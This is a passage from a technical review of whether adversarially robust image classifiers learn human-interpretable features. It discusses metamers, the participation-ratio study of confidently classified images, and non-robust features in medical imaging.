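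This is better evidence than the pictures of gradients, because participants had to name what they saw. It supports a link between robustness and interpretability but also shows that they are not the same thing.

Two later studies suggest that the metamers of a single network may make the problem look worse than it is. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable. But its method could produce natural-looking, recognisable images when it matched the activations of several networks, switching between them every few steps. Part of what makes a metamer unrecognisable therefore seems to be specific to one network, like the perturbations that Nakkiran designed to fool only one network.

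The way researchers search for equivalent images also matters. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a gradient-free search and finds images much further from the original than metamers are. For the late layers of ordinary networks, these images were far easier for other networks to classify than metamers were, but this does not establish that people would find them easier too.

### Images that a network confidently assigns to a class

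Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined all the images to which a network gives a particular label with a probability above 90%. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the probability passed the threshold. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples fill, using the participation ratio

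(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²),

where the λᵢ are the variances of the samples in n directions at right angles, chosen so that the samples do not vary together in any two of them. If all n variances are equal, the ratio is n. If one is much larger than the rest, the ratio is close to 1. For A and B, with variances of 16 and 0.01 within each class, it is about 1.001.

The participation ratio was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for photographs of a single class. A second estimate, based on the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours, was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The paper's summary compares 3,060 with 20, which mixes the two measures, but the gap is very large under either. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was above 130,000 for an ordinary network and about 20 for photographs.

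Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, and the number of dimensions fell as robust accuracy rose. They also looked at samples from four of the networks to see whether they resembled the class:

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Recognisable samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 on average | None |
| 43.21% | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class | None |
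| 60.04% | 307 and 289 for the recognisable classes | Dog and horse |
| 71.07% | 140, 133 and 80 for the recognisable classes | Horse, dog and deer |

The network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% is robust, but its samples are not recognisable. Both are possible because robust accuracy measures performance only on images within 8/255 of a test photograph. A network can classify those images reliably and still give confident labels to random static that is far from any photograph.

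The sampling method probably affects the size of the gap. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so if the search barely changes the noise, the samples will vary in nearly all of them too. The participation ratio therefore partly measures how far the search moved. The 90% threshold for counting a sample also requires a robust network to be unusually confident. Robust networks typically give correct labels a probability of 60% to 70% on test images, while ordinary ones often give 95% or more.

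The comparison with people is also indirect, because Salvatore and colleagues measured only photographs, while the images that people would confidently call a dog also include drawings and noisy pictures. Suppose each pixel value in a class of photographs has a variance of 0.06, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves the objects recognisable. Adding this noise lets the photographs vary in all 3,072 directions, but raises their participation ratio only from 10 to about 14. The gap in participation ratio therefore remains, but the estimate based on nearest neighbours is more vulnerable to this objection.

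### Non-robust features in medical images

Non-robust features that people could not interpret would matter especially in medicine, where a doctor may have to justify a diagnosis. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* repeats the random-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues on five collections of medical images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. It reports balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. Networks trained on the relabelled images scored 59.24% on a collection of tissue samples, where guessing would score 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would score 50%.

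The study also trained networks adversarially so that they would rely mainly on robust features. These networks scored 76.08% on the tissue samples, compared with 88.55% for ordinary networks. On the chest X-rays, they scored 83.68%, only about two points above the networks trained on relabelled images. On tissue images altered by blur, noise and other corruptions, the adversarially trained network scored 45.78%, compared with 24.89% for the ordinary one.

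These results are good evidence that fragile features help to classify medical images, but weaker evidence that people can't interpret those features, because the study assumes this. It states that a trained specialist would see the relabelled images as unchanged images with the wrong labels, but no specialists looked at them. In support, it shows a kidney scan on which the robust network's gradients concentrate on the relevant anatomy, while the ordinary network's look almost like noise.

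The non-robust features might include a faint sign of disease that a radiologist could recognise, like the hairline fracture. The random targets also allow leakage, so part of the 59.24% and 81.62% may come from robust features. The next-class version of the experiment would have reduced this leakage, and asking radiologists to compare the original and perturbed scans would have tested the assumption about what specialists can see.

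### What the choice of perturbations can guarantee

Tsipras and colleagues attribute the recognisable features of robust networks to the choice of perturbations. They train networks to ignore small pixel changes, which people also ignore. Engstrom and colleagues call this imposing a "human prior" on the features.

Such training makes a network ignore certain changes that people ignore, but the network can still ignore other changes that people notice. The unrecognisable metamers show this in real networks, because they produce the same activations as the original images even though people can no longer recognise the object.

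A more general reason why robust features need not be interpretable is that robust usefulness doesn't depend on how pixels are arranged. Suppose someone scrambles the pixels of every image in the same way. All ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances stay the same, and so does the robust usefulness of every feature, once its function is adapted to the new order. Small changes to single pixels are still hard to see. But the images now look like static, and a feature that used to detect a frog's outline responds to scattered dots. Unscrambling the images would make the outline visible again, but the definition of robust usefulness gives no reason to prefer the original order.

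The definition of robustness does not imply that people can interpret robust features, even if it limits an attacker to invisible changes. That limit does imply the weaker claim that people cannot read non-robust features by eye. This would not follow if the limit let an attacker erase a visible decimal point.

The link found in experiments between robust and interpretable features probably depends on the data as well as on the limit on perturbations. People labelled the photographs by the objects in them, so large, high-contrast patterns that predict the labels are often parts of those objects. A hospital's printed marker on an X-ray could break this link if it predicted the diagnosis, because the marker would be as robust as the outline of a bone.

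Ilyas and colleagues conclude that networks will be both robust and interpretable only if engineers explicitly build human priors into training. They also warn against adding those priors afterwards by processing an explanation until it looks natural. If an ordinary network relies on patterns people cannot see, an explanation that shows only recognisable patterns omits part of what determines its answers.
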